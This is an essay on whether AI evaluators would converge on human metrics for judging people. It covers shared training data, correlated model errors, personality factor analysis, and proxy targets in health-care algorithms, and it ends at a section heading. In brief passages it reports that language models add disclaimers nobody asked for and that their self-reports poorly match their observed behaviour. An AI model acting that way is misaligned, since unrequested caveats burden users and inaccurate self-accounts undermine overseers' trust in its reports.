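# Would a capable AI judge people by the same metrics we do?

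## What it would mean for an AI to arrive at the same metrics

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already sort people. They rate job applicants, estimate which defendants the police will arrest again, and select patients for extra care. Humans did this sorting before them, largely by character and usefulness, such as whether people are kind, keep their word, and do their share of the work. A capable AI might come to use the same criteria because they predict how people's dealings with each other turn out, or only because its designers and training text put them there. These two explanations are hard to tell apart.

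Two teams independently build AI systems. A hospital gives both systems the same files on two thousand employees: shift logs, internal messages, patients' complaints and reviews by colleagues. It asks each system to predict who will be a good colleague over the next five years. When the engineers examine how the systems score employees, both teams find a quantity that they would naturally call "empathy" and that has a large effect on the scores.

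The systems may have picked up the same metrics from people rather than discovered them independently. Both probably learned to read from much the same internet, where people discuss empathy endlessly, and the colleagues who wrote the reviews already thought in those terms. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that the trust language models expressed in a scenario about a senior manager varied with competence, benevolence and integrity. The researchers worried that the models were repeating the published literature on trust, so they added four more scenarios. New scenarios can rule out the repetition of a particular study, but the models could still have picked up the general habit of judging people this way from everything else people have written.

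### The terms

An *evaluator* is any system, including a human manager, that takes in information about a person and returns a score, a ranking or a decision. A *metric* is a category of judgement together with a way of measuring it and a weight in the overall verdict. Empathy, for example, becomes a metric once we specify that colleagues rate it from one to ten and that their rating makes up a third of the total.

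Empathy is also a *construct*, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so evaluators have to infer it from indicators. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply this idea from the social sciences to computer systems. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, which a researcher might estimate from income. Income is then a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one the researcher wants to know. It can mislead, because it understates the status of an artist who has a fortune but a low income.

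The *target outcome* is the result that designers build an evaluator to predict, such as loan repayment or, in the hospital, colleagues' wellbeing. It is often itself a proxy. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool in the American justice system, counts a person as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years, although police make false arrests and miss many crimes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that several proxies tend to be available for the outcome of interest, so designers usually have a choice.

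Many present-day evaluators are language models, which developers build in two stages. During *pretraining* the model learns to predict a large body of text, piece by piece. During *post-training* the developers shape it with example conversations, instructions and feedback until it answers questions usefully. These stages are unusually easy to follow in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) because the model it describes, talkie, was meant to have no knowledge of the modern world. The developers pretrained talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. For post-training they used questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then trained talkie further to raise the grades that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave its replies. The modern grader's influence led an earlier, smaller version of talkie to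 answer in listicles after this stage.

*Value learning* means inferring what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback, so that a system can act on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a goal that would explain observed actions. Developers of language models more often train a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A larger gap between the scores moves this probability closer to 0 or 1.

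### Categories, rankings, motives

The claim that machines "converge" on human metrics can mean any of three things. Convergence on categories means different evaluators describe people with the same constructs. Convergence on rankings means they also weigh those constructs in ways that rank people similarly. Convergence on motives means they come to care about the constructs and act on them.

Two evaluators can use the same categories and still rank people differently. Suppose both describe people by warmth and competence, and Ana scores 9 for warmth and 4 for competence, while Ben scores the reverse. An evaluator that puts 80% of the weight on warmth gives Ana 8 and Ben 5, and one that puts 80% on competence swaps those scores. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) models GPT-4.1's estimates of trustworthiness, in a game about entrusting money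 to others, as a function of warmth, competence and their interaction. Warmth had by far the larger effect, and competence without warmth added almost nothing. A hospital looking for a surgeon would presumably want competence to count for much more than warmth.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models trained on the same human preferences can rank answers differently if they are built on different pretrained models. The researchers had ten reward models, built on the Llama and Gemma families of language models, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Across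 54 wordings of the question, Llama-based models favoured words of agency (success, skills), while Gemma-based models favoured words of communion (friends, relationships). The experiment tested how the models score words, not people. Its two categories also came from psychologists' word lists, so it cannot show that the models would have drawn that distinction unaided.

An AI could also rank people as we do without sharing our motives. A con artist may agree exactly with a charity worker about who in the street is the most trusting and kind-hearted, yet rob the people the charity worker admires. The trust-game experiment is a milder example. It used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for an average human player because the model's estimates of trustworthiness were close to people's own. A good stand-in has to rank characters as people do, but it need not prefer the trustworthy ones. The orthogonality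 thesis in philosophy is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

### How much the evaluators share

Agreement is weaker evidence when the agreeing parties have more in common. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) makes this point about the internal representations of neural networks. If strong models trained on the same dataset resemble each other, they may just be good at picking up that dataset's quirks. Resemblance between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have picked up something about the world, and resemblance between a text model and an image model is better still.

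Let W be the claim that human life is so arranged that any good predictor will find empathy useful. Seeing two systems agree multiplies the odds of W by the probability of agreement if W is true, divided by the probability of agreement if W is false. Two systems that learned from the same colleagues' reviews would very likely agree either way. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.06. Systems with nothing in common would agree without W only by coincidence, so the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.1, and the odds would rise eightfold. These numbers are illustrative, but there are measurements for a related problem. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors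 of equal size with correlation ρ, their average is about as good as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

An AI that learns from human ratings of people is the least independent kind of evaluator. If managers have scored ten thousand employees for empathy and a system learns to reproduce the scores, its use of empathy as a metric comes from the managers. Christian and colleagues saw shared ratings produce agreement when they trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on identical preferences. The gap between the models narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two close together, and a pair that another team had trained somewhat differently still differed considerably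 after more than 630,000.

An evaluator that learns from human text alone has no scores to copy, but it has read what people say about one another. Models trained on unusual collections of text show how much this matters. One of the models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which learned only from Polish text printed before 1918, continued a period phrase about Jews in Galicia with a stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. That is a single sample, from a prompt that named the topic. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its model of Classical Chinese likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Today's commercial models vary in character, but Levine and colleagues observe that they are all closely related because they all learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. If two of them agree about empathy,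 that may reflect their shared source.

Agreement between a web-trained model and a model with a 1930 cutoff would mean more, and researchers have begun to compare the judgments of such models. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people guess how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge contested conduct, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. That rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. This is indirect evidence that the two models judge differently, but it doesn't establish why, because they also differ in size, style and post-training. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only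 in its cutoff date.

A more independent evaluator would receive only records of what people did. The best-known attempt is life2vec, a model that Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained on Danish registers of jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses (*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, 2023). The model received a hundred income levels as arbitrary symbols and learned the correct order of all hundred from the life histories alone. It also grouped diagnoses much as medical textbooks do. The language model in *LifeSentence* (2026), using panel data on people's lives, correctly predicted both the type of a person's next life event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, about three times the rate of the next-best deep-learning model.

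So behaviour has a good deal of structure that a machine can find without anyone pointing it out. But in the Danish records given to life2vec, doctors had already classified each illness under an international code, and officials had done the same for each occupation. A model that starts from the human list of diseases can rediscover how those diseases are related, but it cannot discover that another list would have been better. Life2vec could also predict, to a modest degree, how people answer questions such as whether they feel cheerful on most days, but psychologists had written those questions. The experiment did not test whether life2vec would have come up with the concept of cheerfulness, let alone empathy.

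The most independent evaluator would be one that had never seen human data. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is an example, because it learned purely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple linear formulas could reconstruct human concepts, such as king safety or mobility, from the network's internal activity. For many concepts they could, though the reconstruction tended to be incomplete, and success shows that the information is present without showing that the program uses it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also presents evidence that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. AlphaZero is the clearest known case of independent agreement on categories, but those categories concern chess, and the program shared the rules of the game with human players. An evaluator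 of people must have some information about people, so it could not answer the hospital's question with full independence.

### Where agreement comes from

Researchers need to check that the agreement is real before looking for its cause. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the reported global similarity between neural networks came from how researchers had measured it, since the usual scores shift with a network's width and depth. After correction, the networks still placed the same items close together, but little evidence remained that their representations match overall.

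Real agreement can have three causes, which can work together. The category may reflect a real difference between people. For example, employees who notice a colleague's distress may in fact produce different outcomes from those who don't, and any competent predictor would detect this. The learners may also have similar networks and memory limits, which lead them to simplify people in similar ways. Or the systems may share data or designers, and the category was already in the reviews.

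The online essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses sharks and dolphins to distinguish the influence of the world from that of the learner. Water pushed both animals towards the same shape, but that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like it. The essay therefore separates natural abstractions, which are summaries that the structure of the world makes useful to almost any learner, from merely convergent ones, which learners share because their data and training pressures are alike. Agreement among similar systems is consistent with both, and the author says they don't know which kind the current models' notion of "good" is. This matters because convergent agreement can be shallow. Image classifiers and humans both recognise an apple, yet a change that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently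 label it a toaster.

Separating the causes requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Christian and colleagues did this by keeping the ratings and changing the pretrained model. Levine and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the training text, building a "modern twin" of talkie trained on web text. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the old text has many scanning errors and covers different subjects. They also tested the twins only on language, arithmetic and general knowledge, so we don't yet know how the two would judge people.

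### Agreeing and being wrong

None of these causes guarantees that the evaluators are right. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and that the match would hide their shared flaw. Similarly, several American health care programs tried to find the patients with the greatest needs by predicting whose care would cost the most. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. A second vendor that also predicted costs would have produced a similar list with the same flaw.

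Language models share mistakes even on questions with a definite answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so greater capability does not obviously fix the problem. Taking a vote does not fix it either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen gave the right answer.

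Judgements of people mostly have no answer key, unlike law exams. Kim and colleagues had twenty models rate résumés against job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand for comparison, though they acknowledge that such labels are subjective. The models departed from the labels in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. We can't tell from the correlation whether the models shared an error or detected something in the résumés that the labellers missed.

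## What empathy, contribution and consistency measure

Two evaluators that both score people for "empathy" use the same metric only if they mean the same thing by the word. Empathy, contribution and consistency each cover several qualities, and a person can have some of those qualities without the others.

### Empathy

*Empathy at the Gates*, an article on empathy in moral decisions, criticizes researchers for using definitions of empathy that don't overlap. Most researchers distinguish three components: reading another person's feelings, sharing those feelings, and caring enough to want to help. Critics of empathy, such as the psychologist Paul Bloom, often use the word only for sharing feelings, and consider compassion a separate and better motive for helping. A critic and a defender could therefore want the same behaviour from a nurse and disagree only about whether to call it empathy.

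A person can be strong in one component of empathy and weak in another. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* reports that reading and sharing feelings rely on partly different brain regions, and that treatments can affect one more than the other. A skilled manipulator reads feelings without caring about them. For example, a ward manager might notice which junior nurse is too anxious to say no and give her all the night shifts. Another nurse might share her patients' pain so strongly that she avoids the sickest of them. A doctor may care a great deal and still mistake a frightened patient's silence for calm.

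Each of these people would score well on one measure of empathy and badly on another. If the hospital asks its staff to name the emotions in photographs of faces, the manipulative manager may score highest. Colleagues' ratings should measure care better, but a good manipulator is also good at getting high ratings. The most useful evidence would probably be what people did after they noticed someone's distress, especially when helping was inconvenient and nobody was watching.

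Some definitions of sharing also include a standard for how people ought to feel. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* gives the example of someone who reacts very positively to a friend who has lost all their money and is upset. That person responds emotionally to the friend's situation, but the response may not count as empathy because it is inappropriate. An evaluator that uses this definition has to know which responses are appropriate before it can score anyone.

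### Contribution

Saying that someone contributed a lot doesn't specify what they contributed, to whom, or compared with what. A doctor who discharges patients early may help the hospital by freeing beds but harm a patient who then relapses. A nurse who spends an hour training a junior colleague provides less care that day but adds to the care available next year.

The comparison matters even when everyone agrees on what to count. Suppose nurse A can treat 4 patients in a shift alone, nurse B can treat 2 alone, and together they treat 10, because some procedures need two people. One way to measure each nurse's contribution is to count how many more patients are treated when that nurse joins the other. A adds 10 − 2 = 8 and B adds 10 − 4 = 6, for a total of 14. This exceeds the 10 patients treated because both contributions include the four extra patients that the nurses could treat only as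 a pair.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging what each person adds over all the orders in which the team could form. A adds 4 when joining first and 8 when joining second, which averages to 6. B adds 2 or 6, which averages to 4. For a team of n people, person i's share is

(1 / n!) × Σ [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)],

where v is what a group produces and the sum runs over all n! orders.

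| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each produces alone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| What each adds when joining last | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Solo output, plus the extra 4 in proportion to it | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 |

Two of these methods divide up exactly 10 patients, so arithmetic alone doesn't favour the Shapley value. It adds assumptions about fairness, and Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of them:

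- The shares add up to the total.
- Two people who add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares.
- A person who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If we calculate shares for two projects separately and add them up, we get the same result as for the two projects together.

Under the second and third assumptions, effort and need don't affect credit, so a trainee who works hard all day and adds nothing gets zero. The fourth assumption rules out the proportional method in the table. Suppose that in the morning A alone can treat 4 patients, B alone none, and the pair 8, while in the afternoon A alone can treat none, B alone 2, and the pair 2. The totals for the day are the same as before. If we apply the proportional method to each half of the day, A gets 8 and B gets 2, but if we apply it to the whole day, they get 6.7 and 3.3. The Shapley value gives 6 and 4 either way.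 It's not obvious that fairness requires this consistency, since someone might reasonably hold that solo output deserves extra credit.

The calculation also depends on what every possible group would have produced. A ward with 20 staff has over a million possible groups, and the hospital has seen only a few of them at work, so most of the inputs would be guesses.

None of the methods in the table considers that the hospital could hire someone else. If a replacement for A would treat 9 patients per shift together with B, the hospital would treat one fewer patient per shift without A. A's contribution is therefore 8, 6.7, 6, 4 or 1, depending on the method, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

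### Consistency

Calling someone consistent can mean that they behave the same way over time, keep their word, or apply one rule to everybody. A supervisor who humiliates a junior every Monday is consistent in the first sense. If he also carries out his threats and spares nobody, he is consistent in all three. Knowing that a colleague is consistent helps us predict what they'll do, but consistency isn't a virtue by itself.

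Good colleagues can also look inconsistent. A nurse who is brisk with one patient and gentle with another may be following a single rule of giving patients what they need. An evaluator that measured only the stability of her manner would give her a lower score. The usual measure of stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, also misses changes that everyone shares. If the whole staff becomes ruder by the same amount, the correlation stays at 1.

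Language models are an unusually clear example of how self-descriptions can be consistent without being accurate. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model 300 questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it refuses ambiguous requests, and repeated every question thirty times. The models' scores barely changed between runs (the correlations were at least 0.965). But when 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. For example, people rated Llama 4 Maverick as far more guarded than the average model, although it had described itself as slightly less guarded.

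### Looking for categories with statistics

These distinctions come from thinking about cases. Would a learner find anything like them in data about people without being told to look? Psychologists have been trying something similar for almost a century, mostly with *factor analysis*.

Factor analysis starts from a table with people in the rows and descriptions, such as "kind" or "punctual", in the columns. The analyst calculates how strongly each pair of columns correlates, then looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations. In the simplest version, a person's standardised rating on description j is

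x_j = λ_j f + e_j,

where f is the person's level of the factor, λ_j (the "loading") is how strongly the description reflects it, and e_j is everything else. If the e's are unrelated to f and to each other, two descriptions correlate at the product of their loadings. "Kind" and "patient", with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, would correlate at 0.56. "Punctual", with a loading of 0.1, would correlate with "kind" at only 0.08, and if it correlates strongly with "tidy" the analyst needs a second factor.

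The procedure involves human choices. Analysts decide which descriptions go into the table and how many factors to keep. With two or more factors, infinitely many sets fit the correlations equally well, much as we can turn the grid on a map without moving the towns. Analysts usually "rotate" the factors to make them easier to interpret. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022), rotating the factors from a classic set of personality ratings reduced the first factor's share of the explained variation from 32% to 27% and raised the third factor's from 18% to 21%. Finally, analysts name each factor based on the words that load on it.

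To choose the descriptions, many psychologists rely on the *lexical hypothesis*, the idea that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter. The dictionary is then a list of candidate traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled almost 18,000 English terms that describe people. Nobody can rate their friends on 18,000 adjectives, so later researchers cut the list, largely by hand. The ratings that Cutler and Condon reanalysed cover 435 adjectives, and most of the 583 people who supplied them were probably students. (The source describes them as similar in age and education to a panel made up mainly of undergraduates and law students.)

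This line of work led to the *Big Five*: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low moods) and openness to experience. Agreeableness covers some of what people mean by empathy, and conscientiousness overlaps with stable behaviour and keeping one's word. None of the five is specifically about applying the same rule to everyone. The six-factor HEXACO model, which Ashton, Lee and colleagues derived from studies of seven languages, comes closer because its additional factor, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. HEXACO also makes it easier to describe the charming manipulator, who can be pleasant company and still score low on honesty-humility.

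Neither model separates reading feelings from caring about them. Factor analysis might miss that distinction because it groups qualities that usually occur together, so rare exceptions have little influence. In an invented example, reading and caring correlate at 0.70 among 990 ordinary employees, who are joined by ten manipulators two standard deviations above average at reading feelings and two below average at caring. The correlation falls only to about 0.63, and an analyst would probably still treat the two as one factor. A score that averages them would place every manipulator in the middle of the staff. Although the numbers are invented, the people an employer most needs to detect may well be this rare.

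### The Tsimane

If the Big Five described human beings in general, it should appear in every society. Researchers have found support for it in more than fifty societies, but mostly among students and city-dwellers. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, tested it among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and small-scale farming in the Bolivian Amazon. Only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, so an assistant who spoke the language read a 43-item questionnaire aloud to 632 adults in 28 villages. Tsimane has no word for "art", so the translators substituted music, singing, stories and drawing.

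The researchers rotated the factors to match those of American students as closely as possible, then measured the match with a *congruence coefficient*. The coefficient is 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings, and 0.90 is a common benchmark for a good match. The Tsimane average was 0.62. It rose to 0.76 when the researchers dropped the items with reversed wording, which can confuse people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Schooling and fluency in Spanish made no consistent difference. When another sample of 430 Tsimane rated their spouses, the match was slightly worse, at 0.56.

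Gurven and colleagues did find two other coherent factors, which they call prosociality and industriousness. Industriousness combined hard work, thoroughness and perseverance with being unselfish and a reliable worker, which is close to an everyday idea of contribution. Tsimane families pool their labour to produce food, so people there may experience working hard and helping others as much the same thing.

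But some of the difference could come from the questions. Among the Tsimane, "reserved" went together with "talkative" instead of opposing it, probably because people understood "reserved" as "not boastful". *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* also notes that, in countries outside the rich, industrialised West, Big Five questionnaires work less well in face-to-face interviews than online, and the Tsimane interviews were all face to face. Still, the Tsimane aren't the only exception. *Personality traits across countries* cites studies in which only three factors replicated. These were called affiliation, order and dynamism, and roughly correspond to agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. I don't think this evidence shows that five is a fixed number for all humans, or proves that the Tsimane differ from one another in only two ways.

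### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists use a pair of categories much like the Tsimane one. According to Susan Fiske and colleagues, people judge individuals and groups mainly by *warmth* (whether they seem to mean well) and *competence* (whether they seem able to carry out their intentions). Many stereotypes combine a high score on one with a low one on the other, such as the kind but helpless old person or the capable but cold rich person.

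Warmth and competence match the Tsimane factors only loosely, though. Working hard is not the same as being capable, and the Tsimane items for "ingenious" and "original" grouped with prosociality rather than with industriousness. Warmth and competence also serve a different purpose from the Big Five. They summarise what an observer wants to know about a stranger, such as whether the stranger is hostile and able to do harm. Observers would have reason to use these categories even if people differed far more in other respects.

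### Traits in language models

Cutler and Condon looked for personality factors in text alone. They gave DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, the sentence "Those close to me say I have a … personality", filling the gap with two blanks and one of the 435 adjectives. The model represents what might fill each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers, so adjectives that tend to appear alongside similar words get similar lists. The researchers then analysed these numbers the way ratings are usually analysed, although no one had rated anyone.

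About three-quarters of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives correlated in the same direction as in the human ratings. The first three factors had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those in the human ratings, so only the first met the paper's threshold of 0.85 for a fair match. The three looked like agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, while neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly. The words that loaded most strongly on the first factor included "amiable", "sincere", "generous" and "kind", but also "intelligent".

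The results also depended on the model. Large general-purpose models produced similar factors, but a model trained to detect toxic comments produced only one, perhaps because telling toxic comments from harmless ones doesn't require finer distinctions.

Later attempts differ in how much of the Big Five they find. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model read people's personal stories and estimated how likely each trait word was to describe the writer. Five factors similar to the Big Five accounted for 74.3% of the variation. In the human ratings that Cutler and Condon reanalysed, five factors accounted for only 22.4%. The datasets are too different for a strict comparison, but the model may have applied a tidier scheme to the writers than human raters apply to their friends.

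In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) sorted 2,818 trait adjectives into six groups by the similarity of their numerical representations. The tightest group contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent". These words are all unflattering, but they also all have a negative prefix, so the method may have picked up spelling as much as personality. The Big Five distinguished online communities better than the six groups did in a million Reddit comments.

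This supports the Big Five less than it seems to. Sorting words into separate groups differs from factor analysis, where "kind" and "cruel" can be opposite ends of one factor. Bouguettaya and Stuart also checked the competing schemes against a questionnaire designed around the five factors, and the Big Five scored higher, but only by 0.312 to 0.308.

Simple approval and disapproval may be easier to recover than any particular set of traits. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) found one broad factor in language models that runs from socially undesirable to desirable traits. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the corresponding factor in human ratings.

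Some studies that report finding the Big Five personality traits in a model built those traits into their methods. Müller (2026), in *Semantic Factor Analysis*, started with adjectives from a Big Five questionnaire and weighted their representations with data from human participants. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used questionnaire items about the five traits to locate directions for them in a model's internal activity. The directions also separated adjectives that the researchers had not used to find them, so the model does represent the traits in some form. But a study that starts with the five traits can't show that the model would have arrived at them on its own.

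Contreras instead changed the questions to cover behaviours typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None corresponded clearly to a Big Five trait. The number of factors was again partly a choice, since one standard method suggested nineteen.

### The raters and the rated

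In the 1970s Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that personality ratings largely reflect the raters' own ideas about which traits belong together. If I know that Ana is kind but don't know whether she is honest, and I assume that kind people are honest, I will rate her highly on both. Enough raters like me would produce a factor that combines kindness and honesty even if the two were unrelated in real people.

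The language-model results fit this argument, because DeBERTa never observed anyone and still reproduced part of the structure. They also fit the lexical hypothesis that words have this structure because generations of speakers used them to describe real people. Cutler and Condon prefer the lexical hypothesis, though they accept that most of what raters have in common seems to concern the meaning of the words. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the AI systems they tested were better than most laypeople and academic experts at predicting which questionnaire answers go together. This result also fits both explanations, since language may describe people accurately, or people may answer questionnaires according to what the words mean.

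Evidence about particular individuals is more helpful. A shared vocabulary can explain why "kind" and "honest" go together in everyone's ratings, but not why two raters agree on which of their neighbours is kind. Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, reanalysed the Tsimane data and found a general factor on which people's ratings of themselves overlapped with their spouses' ratings of them. The factor also correlated with ratings of their social engagement. The researchers interpret it as social effectiveness, a real quality of the people rated. But spouses talk to each other and may share an inaccurate opinion of themselves.

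In the study by Gurven and colleagues, the assistant who read out the questions also noted how shy each person seemed during the visit. Extraversion scores correlated with observed shyness at −0.58, so the answers captured something about the people who gave them. But openness correlated with it at −0.51, agreeableness at −0.50 and conscientiousness at −0.43. The observations therefore support a real difference between shy and outgoing people, but not five separate qualities. Even that difference may be somewhat inflated, because the assistant had just heard the answers.

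A factor can pass the standard statistical checks without describing behaviour. Contreras's five factors were almost the same in both halves of the data, and the items within each factor agreed closely. But the models' scores for guardedness, the trait that human raters judged most reliably, correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. For responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with AI raters' judgements and at only 0.18 with people's. Although these figures are uncertain because they come from only 25 models, they are a reason to be wary of using one AI system to confirm another's categories.

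*If Gordon Allport was right* takes up another of Allport's objections, that factors describe an abstract average person rather than any actual one. Suppose the faster nurses on a ward make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced. Speed and accuracy would then load on one factor, which we might call competence. That factor could help the hospital decide whom to hire. But each nurse probably makes more mistakes when she hurries, so telling her to work faster would be bad advice.

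## Predictive of what: how the choice of outcome fixes the ranking

Suppose the hospital gets past these difficulties and obtains scores for empathy, contribution and consistency that everyone accepts. It still can't rank people until it decides how much each score should count. It could use data to find the weights that best predict some outcome, but somebody has to choose that outcome first. The ranking depends on that choice even if the learning is flawless, because the same quality can predict one outcome well and another badly. Empathy, for example, may predict a lot about how colleagues feel at the end of a shift and almost nothing about who will repay a loan.

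### Ana, Ben and Cy

In this invented example, Ana scores 9 for empathy, 4 for contribution and 5 for consistency. Ben scores 4, 9 and 5, and Cy scores 5, 5 and 9. Three evaluators each learn to predict a different outcome, weighting the scores to fit that outcome.

| Target outcome | Weights (empathy, contribution, consistency) | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' wellbeing | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
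| Income | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Repaid debts | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.8 |

Each person ranks first once, even though the evaluators all use the same three categories and none has made a mistake. Two systems that predict wellbeing would both rank Ana first, but a system that predicts income would rank someone else first, however capable all three became.

Combining the outcomes still requires choosing how much each one counts. If the hospital takes a plain average of the three totals, Cy wins with 6.5. If it counts wellbeing three times as heavily as each of the others, Ana wins with 6.3 to Cy's 6.2. A powerful AI could pick the outcome itself, but then the ranking would depend on the AI's choice instead of the hospital's.

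The choice of outcome matters less when one person is better at everything. An employee with three 9s would beat Ana, Ben and Cy on every outcome in the table. The choice matters most when people have different strengths, which is also when a manager is most likely to want help.

### Cost and illness

The same problem arose in practice with an algorithm that selected American patients for an extra-care programme by predicting their medical costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could see its inputs, outputs and target, which is unusual. Their data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total costs in the following year. It automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile for the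 programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underrate how ill Black patients were.

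The researchers then trained three algorithms of their own that differed only in their target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost target and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions target. The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The retraining experiment is better evidence about the choice of target because nothing else changed.

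Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Cost was a plausible target because the programme existed partly to save money, and sicker patients do cost more on average. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

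A more capable learner would not have fixed the original algorithm, and more information could have made it worse. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are just as ill as others but see a doctor less often. An algorithm that knows their addresses will predict their costs better and their needs worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same health care case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target is only a proxy.

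### Testing what a score measures

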